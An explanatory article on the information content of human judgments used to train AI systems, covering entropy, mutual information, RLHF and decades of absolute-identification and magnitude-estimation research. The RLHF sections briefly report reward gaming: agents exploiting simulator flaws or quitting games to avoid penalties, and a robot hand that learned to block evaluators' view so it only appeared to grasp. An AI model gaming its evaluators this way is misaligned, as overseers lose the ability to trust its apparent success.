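# How many bits of value information a human judgment can carry

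## What it means for a judgment to carry bits

People train many AI systems by judging their outputs. Someone picks the better of two chatbot answers, or gives a summary four points out of five, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system to get more favourable judgments. The judgments stand in for a full description of what the people concerned want from the system, which nobody has managed to write. How much a single judgment can convey about what they want can be measured in bits. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives.

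The bit is a unit from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1948 with telegraph and telephone lines in mind. Psychologists soon treated a person as a channel from stimulus to response, and measured how many bits got through when people tried to identify tones and lines. An annotator, a person who supplies judgments used to train or test an AI system, can be treated the same way. The input is what the annotator values, and the output is a click, a score or a comment. Value information is the part of the output that depends on the input.

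### How judgments train an AI system

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A designer usually has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is hard to do for most things people care about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot that helps around the house and a car in busy city traffic. Some systems given bad rules have exploited flaws in a simulator to score higher, and others have quit a game early to escape its penalties.

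Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts people's judgments in place of the written rule. Two research groups independently introduced its forerunner, which learned from preferences between behaviours, in 2011, and Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the now standard method in 2017. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps:

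1. People judge examples of the system's output. The usual model treats each response as y = f(person, x, ε), where x is the example and ε is random noise.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that scores outputs as people would. They adjust its parameters until its total error over all the collected judgments is as small as possible, with a penalty that discourages overfitting.
3. They optimise the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, often with another penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point.

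Each request for a judgment is a query, whatever form the answer takes. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the forms in use include comparisons, rankings, scores, corrections, advice on what to do next, and comments in ordinary language.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. For an outcome X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x),

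H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a fair draw from eight cards has 3 bits. An outcome that is certain has none. A yes/no outcome with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.47 bits, written H(0.9).

Noise reduces the information a signal carries by the amount of uncertainty about the message that remains after reception. In an example from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with zeros and ones equally common, and one symbol in a hundred arrives wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 81 bits a second, so the line transmits 919. Subtracting only the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong. If the noise were so bad that the received symbols had nothing to do with the ones sent, half would still match by chance, and the same subtraction would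 give 500 bits a second for a line that transmits no information.

What survives this deduction is the mutual information. Let V stand for what a person values and R for the response. Then

I(V;R) = H(V) − H(V|R),

where H(V|R) is the uncertainty about V that remains, on average, once R is known.

Take a small case. A learner wants to know whether a certain person would like a chatbot to mention side effects whenever it discusses a medicine, and it starts with even odds. It asks, and the person's yes or no matches their real wish 90% of the time. The learner had 1 bit of uncertainty before the answer. Afterwards it is 90% confident one way or the other, so 0.47 bits remain, and the answer carried

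1 − H(0.9) = 0.53 bits.

An answer that is right 90% of the time therefore carries only a little over half as much information as a perfect one. The amount falls quickly as accuracy drops. An answer that is right 99% of the time carries 0.92 bits, one that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19, and one that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03.

Channel capacity is the most mutual information that a channel can pass per use, over all possible distributions of the input:

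C = max I(V;R), taken over p(V).

For the yes/no answer above, with both kinds of error equally common, the maximum occurs at even odds, so the capacity is also 0.53 bits. Shannon proved that with suitable coding a sender can transmit at any rate up to the capacity with as few errors as desired, and at no higher rate. An annotator answering queries does not use such a code, so capacity is best read here as an upper limit that real judgments will usually stay below.

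These quantities don't measure how important a judgment is or whether it is correct. Half a bit about the placement of commas counts the same as half a bit about whether to help someone buy a weapon. An annotator who gives the wrong answer 90% of the time also carries 0.53 bits, because a learner that knew this could reverse every answer. Shannon distinguishes this kind of distortion, which a receiver can undo, from noise, which it can't. But the learner has to know the distortion to undo it, and Casper and colleagues argue that when people assess work too hard for them, their feedback will typically be biased in unknown ways. Such feedback may then mislead a real learner, even if one that knew the bias could extract bits from it.

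### Variety is not value information

Mutual information is symmetrical, so the same quantity has a second form:

I(V;R) = H(R) − H(R|V).

This starts from how unpredictable the response is and takes away the part that would remain unpredictable even to someone who knew exactly what the person valued. Since neither entropy can be negative, and since a response with N options can have an entropy of at most log₂ N,

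I(V;R) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ N.

The table shows how much the number of options, the entropy of the responses and the value information can differ. Only the value information measures what the learner finds out about the person's values. In each row, the item is either good or bad by the annotator's own standards, and both are equally likely before the judgment.

| How the annotator responds | Possible responses | Entropy of the response (bits) | Value information (bits) |
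|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, always right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes/no, right 90% of the time | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Yes/no, by flipping a coin | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes/no, always "yes" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven-point scale, points picked at random | 7 | 2.81 | 0 |
| Seven-point scale, only the two end points used, right 90% of the time | 7 | 1 | 0.53 |

The coin-flipper and the perfect judge produce equally varied answers. Nobody could tell them apart from the entropy of the responses alone.

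It is not always clear which quantity a published figure measures. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents of unequal capacity, puts human feedback at about one to two bits per comparison. A plain choice between two items can carry at most one bit, and only when the judge makes no errors and the learner considered both choices equally likely. Anything above one bit needs a richer response, such as a choice that also records how strong the preference is. The paper estimates the minimum number of comparisons by dividing a gap in capacity between person and machine by two. Dividing by 0.53 instead would make the leading term almost four times as large. The paper presents the formula as a prediction about scaling and says that nobody yet knows the sizes needed to compute a number from it.

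The second form of mutual information is also easier to compute in practice, because the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer is much simpler to calculate than the uncertainty over the enormous number of forms a person's values could take. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár et al., 2011) uses the second form to choose a learner's next query. The method looks for a query whose answer the learner cannot predict, even though each remaining hypothesis predicts it confidently. This means the hypotheses disagree, so the answer will eliminate some of them.

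Houlsby and colleagues describe how a learner that looks only for unpredictable answers can return again and again to cases on the borderline between two categories, though this method works well enough when every measurement is equally noisy. They extended their own method to pairwise preferences, where the same problem arises. If a person likes two essays equally well, their choice between them is nearly random. Even someone who knew the person's taste perfectly could not predict it, so the entropy is close to one bit and the value information close to zero. A more informative pair is one on which the person has a firm opinion that the learner has not yet discovered.

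### From values to what the learner infers

So far the response has been a single noisy step away from the person's values. In fact there are several steps, and each can lose something. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a chain in which latent values shape an inner judgment and the inner judgment shapes a response. The learner sees only the response and the context, and draws its conclusions from those. Writing V for the values, J for the inner judgment, R for the response and L for what the learner infers, the chain is

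V → J → R → L.

Between V and J, people lose information by not seeing or not noticing what matters to them. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object. In another of their examples, people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Between J and R, the form of the query discards detail. Annotators also lose detail by rushing, which employers often encourage by paying per example. Between R and L, the reward model may be too simple to use all the information in the responses.

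The data processing inequality governs the whole chain. If each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, then

I(V;L) ≤ I(V;R) ≤ I(V;J).

No later stage can hold more value information than an earlier one. Suppose the inner judgment matches the person's values 90% of the time, and the person then clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. The response matches the person's values when both steps go right or both go wrong, which happens 86% of the time. It carries 0.42 bits, less than the 0.53 bits in the inner judgment, and the learner cannot recover the difference. Similarly, a reward model's scores add no value information to the judgments behind it, even if it scores a million outputs that no person has read.

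Cao assigns one capacity to forming a judgment and another to expressing it, and the smaller one limits how much information can pass through both stages. Cao notes that this bound is loose, as the example shows. The first step alone passes 0.53 bits and the second alone would pass 0.71, but together they pass 0.42. Cao considers forming the judgment to be the usual bottleneck, citing research on how people simplify a task before they reason about it. That is plausible when the question is hard and the answer can be long. But someone choosing between two buttons can express at most one bit, and after reading two long essays they may well have formed a richer opinion than that.

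The inequality applies only to information that comes through the chain. A learner can also find out about people's values from books, other people's judgments, or the context of the query, since what a user asks about reveals something about what the user wants. Cao counts the information in the context as a separate term.

### What the learner already knows

Both terms of H(V) − H(V|R) depend on the prior, which is the set of probabilities the learner assigns before it receives the judgment. Shannon's example of a message with no information is the digits of π, which a machine at the receiving end can compute without being sent them. A judgment that the learner could have predicted with certainty also carries no information, however sincerely the annotator gave it.

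In the question about side effects, suppose the annotator is still 90% accurate but the learner already gives "wants them mentioned" a probability of 0.9. The answer then carries 0.21 bits instead of 0.53. At a prior of 0.99, it carries about 0.025. These figures are averages over both possible answers. At the 0.99 prior, an unexpected "no" would lower the learner's confidence from 99% to about 92%, leaving it less certain than before.

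For the same reason, bits from repeated judgments do not simply add up. If three people share the same wish about side effects, and each reports it with 90% accuracy and independent errors, the first answer carries 0.53 bits and takes the learner from even odds to 90% confidence, one way or the other. The second adds 0.21 bits and the third 0.12. Real annotators will often add less because, as Casper and colleagues point out, their mistakes can be correlated. If the second annotator always repeats the first one's errors, the second answer adds nothing.

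Authors also differ on whether "capacity" depends on the prior. Shannon's capacity is a maximum over all possible input distributions, so it describes the channel alone. Cao calculates capacity for a given distribution of values in a given context, so the result would be smaller for a group whose values are easy to guess, even if its members judged as carefully as anyone else.

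## How many levels a person can identify on one scale

An annotator who rates a chatbot's answer four out of five has to score it without another answer to compare it with. It is hard to check how well people do this because nobody knows the correct score. In the early 1950s, psychologists studied the same kind of judgment using tones, lights and salt water, where the experimenter does know the correct answer. They found that most people can reliably identify only a handful of levels.

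### The experiment and its arithmetic

In an absolute identification experiment, a person says which of several known stimuli has just appeared, with no other stimulus present for comparison. The stimuli differ in one respect only, such as pitch or length, and have numbers in order of size. Irwin Pollack published a well-known version with tones in 1952. Laming (2025), in *Relativity in Human Judgment*, describes the procedure:

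1. Pollack chose between 2 and 14 pure tones from the range 100 to 8,000 Hz, and kept to that set for a block of trials.
2. On each trial the listener heard one tone from the set, picked at random, for 2.5 seconds. All the tones had the same sound level.
3. The listener answered with a number, counting up from 1 for the lowest tone.
4. Pollack told the listener the correct number.
5. Some 25 seconds later the next tone sounded.

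With two, three or four tones, the listeners made no mistakes. Errors began at five tones and multiplied as Pollack added more.

The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure here, since fourteen tones offer more chances to go wrong than four. Experimenters instead count every trial in a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each response. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of trials on which stimulus i appeared and the person answered j. Let rᵢ be the total of row i, cⱼ the total of column j, and n the number of trials altogether. The transmitted information, in bits per trial, is

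I = (1/n) Σ nᵢⱼ log₂ [nᵢⱼ / (rᵢcⱼ/n)].

The cell would hold rᵢcⱼ/n responses on average if the responses were independent of the stimuli. The formula is the mutual information between stimulus and response, with observed proportions in place of probabilities.

Here is an invented example, in which a listener hears each of four tones 100 times:

| | Answered 1 | Answered 2 | Answered 3 | Answered 4 |
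|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone 2 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Tone 3 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Tone 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Blind guessing would put about 25 trials in every cell. A cell with 90 trials therefore adds 90 × log₂(90/25) = 166 bits to the sum, and a cell with 80 adds 134. Each cell with 10 trials subtracts 13 bits, and empty cells add 0. The sum over the table is 522 bits, or 1.30 bits per trial. Since 2^1.30 ≈ 2.5, the listener conveys as much information as someone who could identify about 2.5 tones without error.

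This listener is right 85% of the time, and every error is a near miss. If the same number of errors had been spread evenly over all the wrong answers, the table would yield only 1.15 bits. The actual figure is higher because a near miss still rules out the distant tones.

### The classic results

As Pollack added more tones, the transmitted information at first kept pace. It began to lag at about 2 bits and levelled off at about 2.5, although fourteen equally likely tones would have allowed 3.8 bits. Other researchers soon found similar limits for other senses.

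| What people judged | Researchers | Stimuli | Limit (bits) | Levels identified without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Pollack | 2 to 14 tones, 100 to 8,000 Hz | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Loudness | Garner | 4 to 20 tones, 15 to 110 decibels | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Saltiness | Beebe-Center, Rogers and O'Connell | 3 to 17 solutions, 0.3 to 34.7 g of salt per 100 cc of water | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | Hake and Garner | 5 to 50 positions | 3.25 | about 10 |

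Later compilations give slightly lower figures. Laming lists 2.3 bits for Pollack's tones, 2.2 for Garner's and 1.7 for salt, and *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists the same values.

Hake and Garner ran their pointer experiment in two versions. Observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100 in one version, and only with the numbers of positions that might occur in the other. The transmitted information was nearly the same in both versions, so allowing more answers did not help people read the pointer more precisely.

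In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed these experiments and others, some then unpublished. The lowest figure was 1.6 bits, for the curvature of a line, and the highest was 3.9 bits, for a pointer that observers could look at for longer. The mean was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers roughly 4 to 10 levels. Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the intuition that finer categories added little, and that the data on pitch supported this intuition.

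Laming sets the limit lower, at five levels on any scale, unless the stimulus includes reference points. On this account, Hake and Garner's observers identified five positions from each of the two marks they had to judge from. In another experiment, people in a darkened cinema identified the equivalent of about 23 angles of a line, and Laming suggests that they used the vertical and the horizontal as references. Five is about right for the results that Laming tabulates for sounds, tastes and smells, but too low for several of the visual ones, which include 6.5 levels for the area of a circle and up to 8 for the length of a line.

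### Whether the curve really levels off

Nizami (2011), in *Memory model of information transmitted in absolute judgment*, argues that transmitted information rises to a peak and then declines as the set of stimuli grows. Nizami attributes the apparent plateau to sampling bias and wishful thinking.

There is certainly a bias of this kind. A table filled by pure chance is never perfectly even, and the formula counts the unevenness as transmitted information. For someone guessing blindly among N stimuli over n trials, the statistical theory that Laming cites implies a spurious average of about

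(N − 1)² / (2n ln 2) bits.

Over 500 trials, that comes to 0.02 bits for 5 stimuli and about half a bit for 20. The inflation is smaller for a listener who can roughly place the tones, because most cells of the table then stay empty. But it still grows with the number of stimuli if the number of trials stays the same, and it could hide a decline.

If Nizami is right, the published limits for large sets of stimuli are too high, which strengthens the case for a low ceiling. Putting too many levels on a rating scale would then reduce the information people convey. The objection has much less force where experimenters ran many trials with a modest number of stimuli. Louis Braida and Nathaniel Durlach used ten tones and collected about 1,875 trials per condition from each of three listeners. With that many trials, even blind guessing would have produced only about 0.03 spurious bits, and the listeners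 still levelled off at around 2 bits when the researchers moved the tones further apart.

### Telling two stimuli apart is far easier

People can hear very small differences when they compare two tones, so the limit on identification does not come from neighbouring tones sounding alike. A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person detects at a set rate, here 75% correct when choosing between two tones. From measurements by Craig Wier and colleagues, Laming estimates that about 2,000 such steps fit between 100 and 8,000 Hz, the range over which Pollack's listeners could identify about five tones. The same is true of vision. In 1863 Alfred Volkmann hung three threads from a bar and moved one with a screw. His observers could detect a 0.8% change in the separation, whereas Hake and Garner's could name only about ten positions of a pointer.

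Part of the contrast comes from comparing different tasks. Picking one level out of 2,000 would convey 11 bits, but a listener who says which of two tones is higher conveys at most 1 bit, and only 0.19 bits at the threshold where 75% of answers are correct. Finding a tone's place among 2,000 steps would take at least eleven such comparisons, even with no errors.

People confuse stimuli that differ by far more than the threshold, and this remains puzzling. Fourteen tones spread evenly over 2,000 steps would be about 150 steps apart, yet listeners presented with that many tones made frequent mistakes.

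Braida and Durlach varied the spacing of their ten tones, which differed only in loudness. The gap between neighbours ranged from 0.25 to 6 decibels, so the whole set covered between 2.25 and 54 decibels. Laming recounts that transmitted information rose over the three narrowest spacings and then stopped rising. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that the same stimulus produces a somewhat different sensation each time, and later researchers extended this idea to whole sets of stimuli. This variation could explain why people misidentify stimuli, but if its size were fixed, moving the tones further apart should have kept reducing the errors.

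Pollack had seen something similar with pitch. Widening the range of tones almost twentyfold, from 100 to 500 Hz up to 100 to 8,000 Hz, raised the limit only from 3.5 tones to 4. And someone who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten in a single series.

The number of stimuli in a set affects accuracy more than the spacing between them. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment by Yves Lacouture and Anthony Marley in which people could tell two neighbouring stimuli apart almost perfectly when those were the only two, but considerably less accurately when the same pair was part of a larger set. People also identify the largest and smallest stimuli more accurately than those in the middle, partly because there is less room for error at the ends. These errors seem to come from difficulty remembering the scale, or turning a sensation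 into a number on it, rather than from the ear or eye.

The only change that improved performance in Pollack's supplementary experiments was playing a reference tone and announcing its number just before the tone to be identified. When the two tones were the same, listeners identified the second with an accuracy equivalent to 10.6 levels. Accuracy did not improve for other tones, even neighbouring ones.

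### Practice and people who exceed the limit

Miller attributed the limit to either learning or the design of the nervous system. For decades, practice appeared to make little difference. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009) recount in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* that one group of listeners, given a monetary incentive, improved by 8.5% after 12,000 trials with only six loudnesses. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky practised with tones for days in a soundproof booth and hardly improved.

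In 2004, Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues reported that three people learning to identify 30 line lengths had improved from an average of 42% correct to 70% over several sessions. However, two of the three were co-authors, and the participants had two attempts at each line. Dodds and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with twelve new participants over ten sessions, giving half of them two attempts per trial and the other half one. Transmitted information rose by 0.84 bits in the two-attempt group and 0.76 bits in the one-attempt group, and neither group had stopped improving by the end.

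Participants might have been using the edge of the screen as a ruler, so the researchers hid the monitor's edges in a second experiment. Six people judged the distance between two dots in a dark room. A mask covered the dots after one second, and only then did the response buttons appear. The gain shrank to 0.55 bits, which still multiplies the number of levels a person can identify by about 1.5.

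Sampling bias probably does not explain these results. With 30 stimuli, the bias could reach half a bit for someone guessing blindly, even though the researchers pooled the sessions in pairs to reduce it. But the number of trials in each pair rose slightly during the experiment, which would shrink the bias over time. The percentage of correct answers, which has no such bias, also rose.

*Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data*, a later paper by the same group (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2010), summarises a larger series of experiments with 58 participants. After about ten hours of practice, the best results were the equivalent of identifying 17.5 stimuli (4.1 bits) for pitch, 12.6 for the distance between dots and 10.4 for the angle of a line. Twenty-two participants passed nine levels, the top of the range usually associated with Miller. The other 36 did not,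 so the limit still describes most people, even after practice.

Dodds and colleagues found that people who started out well also improved more, with a correlation of 0.57. They propose that learning requires a large set of stimuli that the person can easily tell apart in pairs, which would explain why the older studies found so little improvement. Six tones are too few, and loudness may never allow enough levels, since a long series of well-separated ones would have to run from inaudible to painful.

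Another possibility is that line length is not a single scale in the mind. Items that vary in several ways at once allow more bits, as a later section discusses. To check this, the researchers in the 2010 paper had 27 people rate how similar pairs of lines looked, using 16 lines in all, and compared the pattern of ratings with data simulated from a single scale. The two matched well, and the researchers concluded that one dimension was enough to explain the ratings, although they could not rule out a second.

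Earlier work had also challenged the rule. Friedman (1967), in *Absolute judgment of more than 32 categories (5 bits)*, tested line lengths and bisected lines. In the last two of four experiments, the median participants had limits of 28 and 45 categories (4.8 and 5.5 bits), both higher than the best of the 58 participants achieved four decades later. Absolute pitch is the best-known exception. Some musicians can identify 50 or 60 pitches (nearly 6 bits) without a reference note, and Miller admitted he could not explain this. Tan and Pizlo (2002), in *Data Analysis for an Absolute Identification Experiment*, also exclude very heavily practised stimuli and human faces from the rule.

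So 2.6 bits is a good estimate for an ordinary person with limited practice on an unfamiliar scale, but it isn't a fixed property of the human brain.

### Rival explanations of the limit

Laming explains this limit by arguing that there are no absolute judgments. In his account, a listener compares each tone with the one before and can say only that it is much lower, lower, the same, higher or much higher. Five outcomes can carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, very close to what Pollack and Garner found. In an earlier paper, *Autocorrelation in category judgement* (2023), Laming also objects to calling these limits "channel capacity", because engineers state capacity in bits per unit of time and the experiments measure bits per judgment. Defining capacity per use, as in the previous section, avoids the mismatch in units, but a limit of 2.6 bits per judgment still doesn't show how quickly judgments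 can follow one another.

Stewart and colleagues developed the idea into a model that predicts individual answers. If the listener has been told that the last tone was number 4, and the new one sounds three steps higher, the listener answers 7. In the model, errors arise because the listener confuses the latest difference with earlier ones, and because a limited capacity has to cover all the answers that are still possible. The model does not assume that the listener has a lasting memory of how the tones sound.

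Other models assume that people do remember absolute magnitudes. In exemplar models, a person stores every stimulus with its label and looks for the closest match. *An Integrated Model of Choices and Response Times in Absolute Identification* (Brown, Marley and colleagues, 2008) presents SAMBA, a model that combines longer- and shorter-term memory. Its main reference points are the remembered ends of the range, but the previous stimulus sometimes replaces one of them.

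The explanations differ in what they can account for:

| Explanation | Comparison the person makes | Limit persists with wider spacing | Better accuracy at the ends | Influence of earlier stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laming's model of 1984 | With the previous stimulus, in five crude steps | Yes | No | In part |
| Stewart and colleagues | With the previous stimulus and its correct label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
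| Exemplar models | With a memory of each stimulus | Not without an added assumption | Yes | Not yet |
| Brown and colleagues | With the ends of the range, sometimes with the previous stimulus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column refers to findings that any theory has to explain. People's answers shift towards the stimulus on the previous trial, and slightly away from the stimuli two to about five trials back. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects like these. People also make finer distinctions when each stimulus is close to the one before, as expected if they were comparing successive stimuli. Laming's model predicts this too.

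Scott Brown, Marley and Lacouture later reported a finding that was harder for the relative models to explain: accuracy also rises after the largest jumps, such as from the shortest line to the longest. The model of Stewart and colleagues implied extra noise after these jumps, because so many answers remain possible. In a reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), Stewart found the same rise in three more data sets. The original model reproduced some of the rise when fitted to individual trials, and a version in which people sometimes compare the current stimulus with the one two trials back reproduced more of it. Stewart accepted that if people can compare with any earlier stimulus, the relative model becomes an exemplar model, and the two kinds are ends of a continuum.

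Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested the comparison step directly. Sixteen students saw a series of lines drawn from a set of eight, each 16% longer than the next shortest. They had to say how many sizes each line was from the one before, rather than identify it. When the same line appeared twice in a row, they answered "zero" only 35% of the time, and for large jumps they did no better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. If they had identified each line by adding their estimated jump to the true previous line, they would have been far less accurate than 21 other students who identified lines from the same set, and they would not have been more accurate at the ends of the set.

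This is good evidence against the idea that people consciously count steps from the last stimulus. It is weaker evidence against relative judgment in general, as Guest and colleagues partly concede. The comparison in Stewart's model may be automatic. Also, after each answer the students learned only the size of the jump, not the line's place in the set, so they lacked the position to count from that ordinary feedback would have given them. Guest and colleagues reply that this hardly explains why students failed to recognise an exact repeat, which people usually do very well in ordinary identification.

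Improvement with practice is another reason to doubt a purely relative account, at least one with Laming's five fixed outcomes. Someone who learns to identify 12 distances between dots in a dark room must be using finer comparisons, or more reference points, than the theory allows. But pure memory models have trouble explaining the influence of recent stimuli. To match how well people recognise repeats, Brown and colleagues had to assume that people used the previous stimulus as a reference on 62.5% of trials. Guest and colleagues think that is far too many, though they also credit SAMBA with explaining the widest range of findings. A mixture of the two processes is the most plausible explanation at present, but nobody has settled the proportions.

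Researchers can also study the limit without deciding where it comes from. Some assume that a person has a limited number of bits and ask how best to use them, given how bad each kind of error is. *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* cites work of this kind on line lengths. A person who minds large errors more than small ones should then accept many small errors to avoid the largest ones.

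### From tones to values

In these experiments the transmitted information is about which stimulus appeared. A learner in AI training already knows which answer the annotator read, and wants to find out what the annotator values. The limit can still apply. Suppose that an annotator's inner judgment of an answer, J, is a position on a single scale of quality, and that people can name such a position no more finely than they can name a pitch. For a response R and values V, the data processing inequality then gives

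I(V;R) ≤ I(J;R) ≤ about 2.6 bits.

The second assumption has some support. In the study *Beauty isn't special*, people sorted images by beauty into varying numbers of categories. The transmitted information levelled off at 2.3 bits, close to Miller's average for simple sensations.

Laming notes that marking examination scripts resembles absolute identification, but that nobody knows the true marks and results with tones need not hold for scripts. The same teachers could identify tones in the laboratory, Laming adds, so any difference in results must come from the material. An essay or a chatbot's answer can be good in one way and bad in another, and the limit for a single scale applies only to the overall score.

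In real material, some levels are also more common than others, whereas experimenters usually present each stimulus equally often. An annotator who never confuses five levels conveys 2.32 bits per judgment if all five are equally common. If 60% of answers belong on one level, 20% on another, and 10%, 5% and 5% on the other three, the same annotator conveys 1.67 bits.

Earlier stimuli probably influence the scoring of answers in some form too, since the leading explanations all attribute the limit to what people remember of other items. A score of four may depend partly on the answer the annotator read just before, or on the best and worst answers they read that day. Fixed reference examples might help keep scores consistent, as the marks beside Hake and Garner's pointer may have done. But Pollack's results with a reference tone suggest that the benefit of a single example could be very narrow.

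Practice is the hardest part to transfer to value judgments. Dodds and colleagues' participants were told the correct answer after each mistake, for thousands of trials, but there is no correct answer to teach annotators about what they personally value. Training them to reproduce a supervisor's scores may well teach them to use more levels, but the additional bits would describe the supervisor's standards rather than the annotators'.

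## What people convey when they may give any number

The listeners in the last section had to choose from a fixed set of labels. When people may give any number they like, their answers carry no more information than labels do, and often less, even though the answers sometimes range from zero to several million.

### Stevens's method and the power law

In magnitude estimation, people assign freely chosen numbers to stimuli in proportion to how strong they seem. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens popularised the method in the 1950s. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes two versions. In one, the experimenter presents a first stimulus, such as a light, and gives it a number, such as 10, called the modulus. If a later light seems half as bright, the observer should call it 5. In the other, the experimenter sets no modulus, and observers choose their own unit.

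Plotted against the physical strength of the stimulus, S, the typical response R follows a power law:

R = aSᵝ, or log R = log a + β log S.

The constant a depends on the observer's unit, and the exponent β on the kind of sensation. Stevens found exponents of about 0.3 for both loudness and brightness, so a tone with ten times the power gets roughly twice the number. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* lists typical values, including these:

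| Sensation | Exponent | Effect on the response of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | × 1.26 |
| Loudness (measured against sound pressure) | 0.67 | × 1.59 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | × 2.00 |
| Sweetness of sugar | 1.3 | × 2.46 |
| Force of a muscle contraction | 1.7 | × 3.25 |

The exponent for loudness is about twice Stevens's figure because the power of a sound grows with the square of its pressure.

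By 1958 the law seemed to hold for at least 16 kinds of sensation. Stevens concluded that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations, and that the method yields a ratio scale. On such a scale, zero means none and 20 means twice as much as 10, rather than just more than 10 as on an ordinal scale.

### Whether the numbers mean what they seem to

The data relate numbers to stimuli. DeCarlo and Cross (1990) explain in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling* that Stevens could therefore draw conclusions about sensations only by assuming that people report numbers proportional to what they feel. A good fit to a power law can't confirm this assumption. If a listener's sensation grows as S^0.3, where S is the stimulus intensity, but the listener reports the square of that sensation, the responses still follow a power law, S^0.6. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) apply an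 approach by Louis Narens that avoids the assumption by treating the numerals people say as distinct from mathematical numbers. Someone who calls one tone "two" and another "four" may not hear the second as twice as loud.

Stevens's own results show that the choice of method matters. When people sorted stimuli into categories that they tried to space evenly, the relation between the categories and the magnitude estimates was curved for all nine kinds of sensation that Stevens cites. Stevens blamed the categories, but the curve alone doesn't show which method is at fault. Averaging may also explain some of the power law's regularity, since *What are we estimating* (2016) notes that power laws seem to fit data pooled over several people better than data from one person. And if Laming is right that all judgments are relative, an estimate of a tone's loudness reflects more than the tone itself.

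Much of this dispute doesn't affect the number of bits, because a learner that knows the rule behind a distortion can undo it. For example, a listener who squares every number conveys as much information as one who doesn't. Information is lost when the rule varies from person to person or minute to minute in ways the learner can't follow.

### Why unlimited numbers carry limited information

A whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 could carry almost 20 bits, but the amount it actually carries depends on how closely it corresponds to the thing being judged.

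Let X be the logarithm of the true magnitude and Y the logarithm of the reported one, and suppose that together they follow a normal distribution with correlation r. Before the report, the learner's uncertainty about X has a standard deviation of σ. Afterwards it has shrunk to σ√(1 − r²). The entropy of a normal quantity is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant, and the constant cancels, so

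I(X;Y) = log₂ σ − log₂ [σ√(1 − r²)] = −½ log₂(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Share of variance explained, r² | Information (bits) | Equivalent levels without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2.83 | 7.1 |

Estimates that correlate 0.9 with the truth carry little more than one bit, the information in a perfect yes-or-no answer, though most psychologists would be very pleased with a correlation that high. Each further bit requires cutting the unexplained variance to a quarter. Free estimates would need a correlation of 0.984 to match the identification limit of about 2.5 bits.

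The formula is exact only for normal distributions. If the true log magnitudes are normal but the reports are not, it gives the minimum information the reports carry. If the true values are spread evenly over a range, as laboratory tones often are, that minimum is about a quarter of a bit lower. The figures below are therefore approximate.

### Each estimate depends on the one before

Jesteadt, Luce and Green (1977), in *Sequential Effects in Judgments of Loudness*, asked four observers to judge 27 levels of a tone, from 36 to 88 decibels, in random order. They could type any whole number, keeping the ratios between numbers equal to the ratios between loudnesses. Each observer gave about 1,600 estimates in each of two experiments.

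On average, the tone explained 76.5% of the variance in an observer's log estimates, so by the formula one estimate carried about 1.04 bits of information about the tone. Garner's listeners conveyed more than twice as much when they used fixed labels, although the range of levels was wider.

Adding the previous tone and the previous estimate to the prediction raised the share of variance explained to 84%. With both tones held constant, an estimate twice as high as usual made the next one about 30% higher on average. The link was strong when successive tones were similar and almost absent when they were far apart.

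Earlier studies had traced such effects back as many as five trials, as the last section described for identification. Jesteadt and colleagues argue that this was mostly a product of the analysis. Even if each estimate directly affects only the next, an early tone can indirectly affect estimates several trials later, and this effect will show up in an analysis that leaves out the trials in between. Once they controlled for the previous trial, earlier trials added almost nothing, in their own data and in a set of identification data.

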